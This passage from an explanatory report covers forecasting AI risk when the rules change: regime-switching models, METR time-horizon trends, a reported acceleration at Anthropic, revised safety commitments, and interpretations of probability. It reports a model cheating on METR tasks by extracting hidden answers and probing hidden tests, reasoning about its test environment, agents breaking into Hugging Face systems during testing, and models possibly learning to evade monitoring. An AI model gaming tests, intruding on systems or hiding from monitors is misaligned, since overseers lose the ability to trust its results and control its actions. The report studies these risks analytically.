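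b_next = 0.95b′ + 0.05(1 − b′) = 0.05 + 0.90b′

Harmless months push her belief down, and the chance of an unseen switch pushes it back up. The two effects balance when b_next equals b. Substituting the formula for b′ and multiplying out gives

20b² − 41b + 11 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is b = (41 − √801)/40, or about 0.32. Even if the harmless months continue indefinitely, the forecaster's probability for the dangerous state settles at about 32 per cent, and her forecast of harm at about 3.9 per cent.

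*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* sets out the same calculation for economic data and suggests starting from the long-run share of time that the process spends in each state, which here is 50 per cent. The table compares this forecaster with one who also starts at 50 per cent but believes that the state never switches.

| Harmless months so far | Forecast if the state can switch | Forecast if it never switches |
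|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 24 | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 3.9% | 1.03% |
| 120 | 3.9% | 1.00% |

The uncertainty in the middle column is partially reducible. After two harmless years, the forecast falls from 5.5 to 3.9 per cent. Another eight hardly change it, because old evidence about the state goes out of date as quickly as new evidence arrives. But if an inspector could tell the forecaster for certain that last month's state was calm, her forecast would drop to 1.45 per cent at once.

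The two-step update comes from regime-switching models, which the economist James Hamilton brought into wide use with a 1989 paper. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) describes many economic quantities as behaving quite differently in recessions than in normal growth. Economists see only the figures and have to infer the regime from them.

### A Bayesian who assumes fixed rules

The colleague in the right-hand column also applies Bayes' rule correctly every month, and her forecasts are better if the state never switches. If it does switch, she becomes overconfident. After ten harmless years, she considers the dangerous state about 93,000 times less likely than the calm one. If harm then occurs, the forecaster who allows for switching raises her forecast from 3.9 to 8.1 per cent, while her colleague's stays at 1.00 per cent.

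If the state has become dangerous, the colleague will need about 79 months of evidence, on average, before she considers the two states equally likely. The dangerous state lasts only 20 months on average, so it will usually end before she notices it.

A frequentist who assumes a constant rate makes the same kind of mistake. After 120 harmless months, his 95 per cent upper bound on the monthly chance of harm is 2.5 per cent. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over constant rates gets 2.4 per cent. Both bounds are below the correct model's forecast of 3.9 per cent, and far below the 10 per cent chance in the dangerous state.

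More data can make the frequentist and the Bayesian more confident without making them right. Over 10,000 months the world would spend about half its time in each state, and harm would occur in about 550 months. Both would estimate the rate at 5.5 per cent, with an interval from about 5.1 to 6.0 per cent. The actual chance in each month would be either 1 or 10 per cent, so the interval would never contain it. The estimate would be useful to an insurer who wanted the average cost of harm over many decades, but it would mislead somebody deciding what to do next month.

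Statisticians call this problem misspecification, meaning that the true process is not among those the model allows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the usual claim that enough data will identify the best hypothesis depends on a tacit assumption that the set of hypotheses contains the truth. They think neglecting the risk that it doesn't is to some extent unavoidable, because nobody can draw useful conclusions without some assumptions. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, stresses that a possibility missing from a model does not widen the model's error bars. Averaging over several models doesn't solve this, because somebody has to choose which models to include.

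Lo and Mueller describe a computerised share-trading strategy, simulated on actual prices, that lost about 25 per cent in three days in August 2007. If returns followed a bell curve and daily swings were the same size as in 2006, such a loss should happen about once in 6.4 billion years, so the assumptions were evidently wrong. The strategy's average returns had been shrinking almost every year since 1995, and Lo cites his earlier work with Amir Khandani, in which they suggested that too many funds were making the same trades. A longer history of share prices would have done little to explain the loss, because the crowding was recent.

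Some traders protect themselves with a stop-loss rule, which makes them reduce their bets after losing a certain amount, regardless of their model's output. Critics call such rules arbitrary. Lo and Mueller reply that this criticism assumes the model describes the world completely. But they add that managers who cut their positions on 7–9 August 2007 locked in their losses and missed a sharp recovery on the 10th.

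These examples qualify Lo and Mueller's advice to prefer a Bayesian perspective at Level 4. A model in which the state could switch helped the successful forecaster, and frequentists can use such models too. Hamilton estimates the fixed quantities in his model by maximum likelihood, a standard frequentist method, and uses Bayes' rule only to infer which regime is in force. Bayesian methods have a clearer advantage when there are too few past switches to estimate those quantities, because a prior can supply the missing information.

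### A regime that has never occurred

The forecaster in the last example knew how dangerous the dangerous state was, and in practice she might have learned this from earlier episodes. Sometimes there are none. Suppose that an AI system causes serious harm in 0.1 per cent of months under present conditions. There is a 2 per cent chance that next month it will be working under conditions that have never occurred before, perhaps because its developer has connected it to some new piece of infrastructure. The forecast for next month is

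forecast = (1 − h) × p_old + h × p_new

The forecast monthly chance of harm is (1 − h) × p_old + h × p_new, where h is the chance of a change, p_old is the monthly chance of harm under the old conditions and p_new is the chance under the new ones. If h is 2 per cent and p_old is 0.1 per cent, the forecast is 0.098 per cent plus 2 per cent of p_new. It therefore ranges from about 0.1 per cent if the new conditions are perfectly safe to about 2.1 per cent if they make harm certain.

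Past data can establish p_old as precisely as anyone likes, but it does not narrow the range. The probability of everything observed so far depends on p_old and perhaps on h, but not on p_new. If a forecaster's prior treats p_new as independent of p_old and h, updating by Bayes' rule leaves her beliefs about p_new unchanged, however much of this data she collects.

So two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree permanently about the risk. Someone who considers every value of p_new equally likely expects it to average 50 per cent, and forecasts about a 1.1 per cent chance of harm next month. Someone who expects p_new to be 1 per cent forecasts about 0.12 per cent. When the rules were fixed, more data made the forecasts of people with different priors converge, but here a million more months under the old conditions would still leave the first forecast about nine times as high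 as the second.

Theory can connect the old conditions to the new. If an engineer has good reason to think that the change could multiply the risk by at most ten, p_new is no higher than 1 per cent and the forecast can't exceed about 0.12 per cent. The conclusion is only as reliable as the reason for the factor of ten, which can't be checked against the old data.

Testing in advance can help much more. Suppose engineers reproduce a month under the new conditions in 100 independent trials and see no harm. The 95 per cent upper bound on p_new is then 2.95 per cent, which lowers the top of the forecast's range from 2.1 to about 0.16 per cent. No number of observations under the old rules could lower it that far. But the trials must reproduce the new conditions faithfully, which is hard to judge before anybody has experienced them.

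The monthly chance of a change, h, is often uncertain too. Someone with a uniform prior over h who has seen 48 months pass without a change would estimate a 1 in 50 chance of one next month. That calculation treats h as constant. If the developer has just announced a new product, the 48 months without a change are a poor guide to the current value of h.

### Is every change of rules a fixed rule in a larger model?

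A sceptic might object that Level 4 is just Level 3 with a more complicated model. The spring switches between two periods, but a larger model that includes both periods and the chance of a switch would never change.

Hamilton gives a good argument for always looking for a model of how the rules change. Suppose an economic series follows one equation until a certain date and another afterwards. An economist can fix the forecasts by switching to the new equation, but this does not describe how the data came about. Some imperfectly predictable force must have caused the break, since nobody would claim it was certain from the start to happen on that date. A complete account therefore needs a probability for the change itself. It should usually also allow the process to change back, because recessions and financial crises end and governments reverse their policies.

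Lo and Mueller accept that one can always turn uncertainty about which model applies into uncertainty about the fixed quantities of a single "meta-model". They write that whether this is useful depends on how complex the meta-model is and what it is for.

The concession matters in practice when the regimes are few, recur, and leave different traces in the data, and when the chance of switching stays roughly constant. The oscillator meets all these conditions. Even then, learning can be slow. In the example with the calm and dangerous states, a forecaster who could see the state directly would need about 475 months, or almost forty years, to estimate the 5 per cent switching rate with a standard error of one percentage point. The rate matters because the forecast after a long harmless run would settle at 1.9 per cent if the rate were 1 per cent a month, and at 4.7 per cent if it were 10 per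 cent.

Real forecasters can't see which regime they are in. Hamilton notes that there are often too few switches to estimate accurately what makes them more or less likely, and that most applications assume only two or three regimes for the same reason. Even testing whether the regime changed at all is difficult, because if there is only one regime, the chance of switching out of it has no meaning and the usual statistical test doesn't work as intended.

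Some models don't fix the number of regimes in advance. *Markov Switching* (2020), a review of the field, describes one in which the number can grow without limit. Such a model can allow for a regime that has not yet occurred, but predicting what would happen in it requires assuming that unseen regimes resemble seen ones in some way, for instance that they all come from a common distribution. This is partial pooling again, applied to regimes instead of test subjects. It is reasonable if there have been thirty regimes and the next looks like another of the same sort, but if there have been only two, the predictions depend mostly on the prior.

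When a missing quantity never affects the data, a forecaster's belief about it always depends on her prior, as with p_new. The same problem arises when two larger models fit the whole past equally well but disagree about the future. One might include a dangerous regime that starts only after a system passes some level of ability, while the other has no such regime. Until a system passes that level, both models give the same probability to everything anyone observes, so the ratio between her degrees of belief in them does not change. She can reason coherently with a larger model, but using one does not make her uncertainty fully reducible.

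A larger model also assumes fixed rules, but at a higher level. The 3.9 per cent forecast depended on knowing that the state switches in 5 per cent of months. If the forecaster had to learn that rate as well, she would conclude from an endless harmless run that switches were very rare, and her forecast could fall towards 1 per cent. She would be right if the switching rate were constant, but if it could change too, she would need a still larger model. At some point she has to treat a rule as fixed, and data interpreted using the model that assumes this rule cannot show that it is in fact fixed.

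### Does the uncertainty belong to the world or to the model?

The larger-model objection also bears on whether uncertainty about a change of rules is aleatoric or epistemic. In the model with calm and dangerous states, a switch between them is random, so uncertainty about it is aleatoric. A more detailed model that included the causes of the switch could make that uncertainty epistemic, as with the coin toss.

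*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering reliability, calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if she doesn't. The distinction therefore depends partly on her choices. More recently, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues) criticises machine-learning researchers for confusing a model's uncertainty about its predictions with properties of the process that produces the data.

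*Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies panel's review of a method for estimating earthquake hazards, describes an analyst studying a site in the eastern United States. She could treat earthquakes there as random events with a constant average rate, or she could model individual faults, each with an unknown position, size and amount of stress. Because little is known about the faults, both models would give about the same average hazard, but with the fault model she would classify much more of the uncertainty as epistemic.

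The panel concluded that the label by itself shouldn't affect a decision, just as it makes no difference to a bet on a single coin toss. But ignoring the label can still lead to mistakes in combining probabilities. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that uncertainty about a shared cause makes events depend on each other. Suppose a system has two safeguards with the same failure rate, which is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Each safeguard has a 5.5 per cent chance of failing. Multiplying 5.5 per cent by itself gives a 0.3 per cent chance that both will fail, but the correct figure is the average of 0.01 and 1 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent. A hidden dangerous state can link safeguards in the same way, because a change of rules that weakens one may also weaken the other.

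The panel also found that decisions should sometimes allow for what people may learn later. If the estimated hazard rises after a building is finished, strengthening it can be very expensive, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest saving. An engineer may therefore have reason to build more strongly where new research is likely to revise the estimate than where the same estimate is unlikely to change.

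## Which parts of AI risk have changing rules?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a record of AI capabilities that goes back to models from 2019. Forecasters often extrapolate from this record to predict when AI will reach some ability, so it is a good place to look for a change of rules.

METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compares the results with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. If a task takes a person time t, METR models the AI's chance of success as

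p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent, so METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The other quantity, β, sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance on a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours.

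### A forecast for February 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more tasks, put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since the start of 2024.

These rates soon lead to very different forecasts. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR estimates its horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. A forecaster who starts from the first model and assumes a doubling time of d days predicts that the second will have a horizon of

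60 minutes × 2^(346/d)

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, old set of tasks | 9.0 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new set of tasks | 14.8 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours. The old rate was much too slow, and both of the newer ones came fairly close.

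The comparison is biased toward the newer rates, though, because METR fitted them to data that included models from 2025. A forecaster in February 2025 could not have used those rates. By March 2025, METR suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but only a few models supported that suspicion at the time.

The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain. Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's software made the fitted curves too shallow and exaggerated the horizons of strong models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less, so the correction by itself would make the recent trend look slower. The 12-hour estimate includes the correction, but the 89-day doubling time does not.

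Other reasonable choices would also change the result. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and leaving those out reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting different curves reduces recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people are also noisy, and correcting for that might reduce the horizon by between 0 and 60 per cent. The choice of tasks matters most, and often creates a margin of error of a factor of two in either direction.

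None of these corrections alone would bring 12 hours down to 3.2, so the evidence against the old rate is fairly strong. But a range from 6 to 24 hours includes both 9.0 and 14.8, so this one model can't show whether the doubling time was closer to 109 days or 89.

The curve can even give a model a shorter estimated horizon when the model improves. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

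A single trend fitted to the whole period shows little sign of a change. In METR's January update, the doubling time since 2019 was 196.5 days, almost the same as the 195.8 days that the old tasks gave for a similar period. The confidence interval on the old tasks ran from 162 to 223 days, so it excluded the recent rate. This is the mistake described in the previous section, where a forecaster estimates the average of two regimes very precisely but is wrong about both. Dror Poleg, a writer, keeps a chart of METR's estimates that extends to April 2026 and shows a similar difference, with a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and about 129 days since 2023.

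### How can a forecaster tell a new regime from noise?

Suppose the doubling time suddenly drops from 207 days to 89. After about 156 days, the horizon will be twice as long as the old trend predicts. Since the margin of error for one model is about a factor of two, a forecaster who knew the old trend exactly would need about five months to see a clear departure from it. If the doubling time dropped only to 129 days, she would need more than eleven months. If she looked for a break every time a company released a model, she would sometimes mistake chance variation for one.

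Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to guard against this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by testing each of eight curves on data it hadn't yet been fitted to. The simplest curve was a straight line, and others included two separate lines, a line with one bend, and curves that steepen continuously. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve that merely follows the noise in old data will usually predict new data badly. The researchers also checked whether removing any single observation would change which curve did best.

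They applied the test to four measures of progress from 2022 or later. Three showed strong evidence that progress had sped up: METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score; and an index of mathematics results. The best predictions came from using one line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

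The fourth measure, from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at writing working code, with no outside tools. The lack of acceleration could mean that progress sped up only on the kinds of task that developers had concentrated on, and the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed an acceleration.

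The researchers are less sure when the change happened. Epoch AI estimated that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's series sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Yet OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. Either the April estimate is imprecise or reasoning models weren't the whole cause. Developers made several changes around that time, including using more computing power for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

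The index's units are also hard to interpret. The essay *General capability* compares them to IQ points, because the modelling assumptions determine how large a step each point represents. If the index rises twice as fast, that doesn't necessarily mean ability is growing twice as fast in any other sense. METR's measure has more natural units, but it covers only the kinds of task METR chose.

A forecaster who accepts the break may still not know the new rules. Epoch's researchers found that several steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so they could not determine a growth rate. One of the eight candidates, a hyperbola, goes to infinity at a definite date, which a straight line never does. The choice between such curves depends heavily on what a forecaster believed beforehand, as it did for the models in the previous section that fit the whole past equally well.

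Uncertainty about the doubling time affects some forecasts more than others. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in January 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, June 2027 with 129 days, and April 2028 with 207 days. These dates span only fifteen months. But forecasts of the horizon two years after February 2026 range from about 140 hours at the slowest rate to about 3,500 at the fastest. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues warn that margins of uncertainty grow so quickly under exponential growth that the median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

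Some of the inputs to AI progress have been much steadier. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report that the computing power available per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and that the amount used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about four a year over the last decade. A forecaster can treat these growth rates as nearly fixed rules for a few years, but still has to guess how computing power will turn into abilities.

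### A possible second break

In November 2026, METR reported evidence of another acceleration, this time within Anthropic, after its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it.

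If METR is right, AI systems produced under the old rules help to bring about the new ones, unlike Lo and Mueller's weight on a spring, whose position had no effect on when its period changed. In that case, past switching rates may be of little use for predicting the next switch.

The new evidence has weaknesses. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other caveats from METR's report. Progress might have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement.

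A one-off jump can also look like a faster trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make a faster rate more plausible. Forecasters need to distinguish the two because the old rate is still a good guide only if progress jumped once.

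Outsiders couldn't see those unreleased models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, saying the evidence might help other developers go faster. Globaia reports that METR itself concluded the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. As in Young's example of the two casino tables, Anthropic's staff can reduce some uncertainty that nobody could reduce by watching public releases, however long they watched.

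### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A new regime can also make the measurements that forecasters use to detect it less reliable. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. It extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer on one task, and used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests on another. METR (2026) therefore calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

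| How METR treated the attempts with cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. A forecaster can't use them to choose between the old growth rate and the new one. Starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a doubling time of 207 days predicts about 19 hours by the date of METR's report, while 89 days predicts about 36. Both predictions fall within both stated intervals. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

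The rule for scoring cheating hardly mattered when models rarely cheated, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough that the result depends on it. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce the random error in each of the three values but would not show which scoring rule is right.

The other problem is a shortage of difficult tasks. METR's set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR already described the expanded set as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours have times from people who completed them, and METR estimated the rest. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers writes that many people overstate its precision.

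METR can add longer tasks, so the limit is not permanent. But timing a person on a month-long task takes a month, and by the time METR has built a set of such tasks, the models may be too capable for it to measure. Changing the tasks also changes earlier estimates. With the January update, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Both changes made past growth look faster, though neither model had changed. Epoch has also revised its index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on rebuilding it with a Bayesian model.

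METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a very precise result may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Incidents of a new kind

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions on computers) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR's *Featured Research* includes an investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

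An analyst who had estimated the risk a month earlier by counting similar break-ins might have found none. If she had counted from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, forty months without a break-in would have given a 95 per cent upper bound of 7.2 per cent on the monthly probability of one. But most models in that period could not have carried out the attack, so the absence of break-ins by them was weak evidence about the models that could. If only the last five months were relevant, the bound would be 45 per cent.

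The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from the reference class, the set of past cases from which the analyst takes her frequency. She might do better to count tests of capable agents instead of months, but she would need the developers' records. She would also need to have thought of this kind of incident in advance, because a count of fraud, harmful advice and other familiar misuse would not have included it, however long the count ran.

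After the break-in, she has one case. Developers will presumably change how they isolate agents during tests, which would lower the rate of incidents. They will also test more capable agents, which might raise it. Even a careful count of incidents before July would therefore describe conditions that no longer apply.

New tools can also change a count without a matching change in the underlying danger. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, which it treats as a sign that AI is finding them at scale. An analyst who used disclosures to measure how flawed software was would conclude that it had suddenly got worse, even if programmers were writing code as before and people and machines were just searching harder and better for flaws. Figures on the misuse of AI have the same weakness, since they rise when companies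 get better at detecting misuse and fall when users get better at hiding it.

### Commitments that developers can revise

Forecasts of AI risk usually include an assumption about what developers will do when a model looks dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

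Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster saw a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic's safeguards would be inadequate within a year. Because she trusted the pledge, she put the chance that development would continue in that case at only 10 per cent. Her forecast of development without adequate safeguards was therefore 2 per cent. If the new policy led her to raise the second estimate to 60 per cent, her forecast would rise to 12 per cent, although she had learned nothing new about the models.

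Anthropic announced its new policy openly, so anyone could revise a forecast the same day. Lo and Mueller's casino, by contrast, changes its rules without notice. But a forecast for the next five years also has to allow for future announcements. If a developer has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning a commitment each year, the commitment has only about a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years. Such policies are too few and too new for anyone to estimate the yearly chance well by counting how often developers abandon them.

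The months after the rewrite were no easier to predict. In an essay dated 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models. METR, whose investigation covered the same period, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This finding is compatible with Amodei's essay, because he was asking for a change that the industry had not yet made. Still, a forecaster who had used either the essay or Anthropic's recent speed as a guide to the following year could easily have gone wrong.

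People can also disagree about what an unchanged policy requires. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had apparently crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promising that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

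Institutions also respond to forecasts, unlike the weather. If a prediction of rapid progress persuades companies or governments to slow down, the progress may not happen, and the prediction will look bad even if it was sound when made.

### What could data settle about loss of control?

Some people worry that developers might lose control of an AI system that pursues its own ends. Testers can already count some possible warning signs, such as how often a model cheats or conceals what it did. But METR argues that models currently can't cause a catastrophic loss of control mainly because they aren't capable enough, and it expects their goals and tendencies to matter more as they improve. If so, years without a catastrophe mostly show that the models were too weak to cause one. Those years are like the harmless months under old conditions in the previous section, which didn't change a forecaster's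 beliefs about the new conditions.

Even a fall in detected misbehaviour would be hard to interpret. METR writes that it was somewhat reassured because OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. If a forecaster thinks a sharp fall is equally likely whether training has made a model honest or taught it to hide its misbehaviour, observing the fall leaves the ratio between her degrees of belief in the two explanations unchanged.

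A different kind of evidence could tell them apart. METR thinks tests before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check. Such access might reveal how a particular model came to behave as it does, but it would not provide a sample of catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

Loss of control therefore has parts at different levels of uncertainty, as did the cash in Lo and Mueller's trading fund. Misuse does too, because a trial such as Hong and colleagues' can measure how much particular models help particular people, but how often people misuse AI also depends on later models, safeguards and who wants to do harm.

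The table sorts five components of AI risk by the level that seems to fit each best. The sorting is this report's own judgement.

| Component | Closest level | What data could settle | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a fixed model on a fixed test | 3, fully reducible | The rate, as closely as the budget for runs allows | The result of the next run, and whether real use resembles the test |
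| Frequency of misuse | 4, partially reducible | The recent rate of detected misuse with present models and safeguards | Undetected misuse, new kinds of misuse, and the rate after the next model or safeguard |
| Date of a capability | 4, partially reducible | The present level, if the tests are hard enough, and roughly how fast it has been rising | When the rate will change again, and to what |
| Response of institutions | 4, with parts near 5 | What developers and governments have promised, and how they have acted so far | Whether they will keep their promises under pressure, and how they will react to something new |
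| Loss of control | 4 for warning signs, near 5 for a catastrophe | How often present models cheat, deceive or evade limits where testers can see | Whether much more capable models will behave the same way, and whether anyone could stop them |

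## Can an event that happens at most once have a probability?

A forecaster can say that there is a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity this century, even though nobody has a count of past AI catastrophes. Whether that claim means anything depends on what a probability is, and it may mean nothing if probabilities are frequencies.

### A long series of like trials

Richard von Mises worked out the strictest version of the frequency reading in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (published in German in 1928). He held that a probability exists only within a "collective", a long series of like observations that he idealised as endless. In a collective, the share of observations with some feature settles towards a fixed value, which is the feature's probability. That value must also stay the same in any part of the series picked out by a rule that doesn't depend on the results, such as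 taking every second observation. Coin tosses that strictly alternated between heads and tails would fail this second condition, because a gambler who bet only on every second toss could win every time.

Von Mises used life insurance as an example. If about 1.1 per cent of insured men die in the year after they turn forty, that is the group's probability of death. He thought the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for one particular man, however much his doctor knows about him. He also set aside the question of whether Germany would one day go to war with Liberia, because such a war does not belong to a long series of similar cases.

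On von Mises's view, a single century doesn't have a probability of ending in extinction, much as a single molecule doesn't have a temperature. A forecaster's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of AI extinction is therefore neither too high nor too low. This doesn't make the danger small, but von Mises would have left assessing it to other kinds of reasoning.

### Which past cases count?

A less strict frequentist might look for a series that includes this century, but many series do, and they give very different probabilities. The table applies Laplace's formula for the chance of the next event, (k + 1)/(n + 2), to rough, illustrative counts.

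| Past cases | Number (n) | Extinctions (k) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Major new technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Other human species alive when ours spread out of Africa | 4 | 4 | 83% |

None of the rows matches AI well. Almost every past century lacked any technology that could have killed everyone. Most technologies do nothing until somebody uses them, whereas AI agents can pursue a goal over many steps. The last row counts AI systems as a new species, and researchers still dispute how much our ancestors contributed to those extinctions. A narrower class would fit better, but the narrowest, centuries with advanced AI, has no completed cases.

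An insured man belongs to several groups with different death rates. Von Mises took this to show that none of these rates is the man's own probability of dying. Anyone who wants a probability for the single case has to choose a group, and philosophers call the problem of which one to choose the reference class problem.

The other main difficulty is that long-run frequencies are hypothetical. In *“Mises redux” — Redux*, Alan Hájek (1996) gave fifteen arguments against identifying probabilities with the frequencies that actually occur. If somebody tosses a coin once and then melts it, the actual frequency of heads is either 0 or 1. If she tosses it three times, the frequency can't be one half. If probabilities were actual frequencies, an AI catastrophe this century would have a probability of either 0 or 1, and nobody would know which until the century was over.

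Frequentists can avoid these results by appealing to the frequency of heads that would emerge if the tosses went on forever. But nobody can observe an endless series, and any finite record is compatible with any limit. The limit also depends on the order of the results. If heads and tails alternate forever, the limit is one half. Because that series contains infinitely many of each, the same results can be rearranged into a repeating pattern of two heads and one tail, which changes the limit to two thirds.

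Defenders answer that the endless series is an idealisation, like the frictionless surfaces of physics. That seems reasonable for a die, which people can roll many times, but less convincing for a century. If the world were deterministic and every repetition of this century started from exactly the same conditions, they would all end the same way. If the conditions varied, the frequency would depend on which ones varied and by how much, and somebody would have to decide that.

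Rejecting frequentism does not get rid of the reference class problem, as Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and asks only that they be consistent with each other, can ignore reference classes. But then her probabilities could be almost anything, and it is unclear why they should guide anyone's actions. If she adds a more informative rule, such as matching her belief to the known frequency, she has to choose which reference class to take the frequency from.

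Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. The chance of extinction given that AI is a major technology can then differ, without contradiction, from the chance given that AI resembles a new species. He concedes that someone who has to form a belief still faces the original difficulty, since she may think AI fits both descriptions to some extent. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise says the real problem is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a credence. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions but can't solve it for an individual case, and human extinction is an individual case.

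### Beliefs that show in choices

The alternative to frequencies began with people's decisions. In an essay of 1926, "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks she knows the way but isn't sure. She sees somebody across the fields whom she could ask. If taking the wrong road would cost her L minutes and crossing the fields would cost c minutes, and she has probability p of being right already, asking is worth the trouble when c is less than (1 − p) × L. If she finds the choice exactly balanced, then

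p = 1 − c/L

Suppose taking the wrong road would add an hour to a traveller's journey, and she would walk for up to 15 minutes, but no longer, to ask the way. Her degree of belief that she is on the right road is then 1 − 15/60, or 75 per cent, even if she makes the journey only once.

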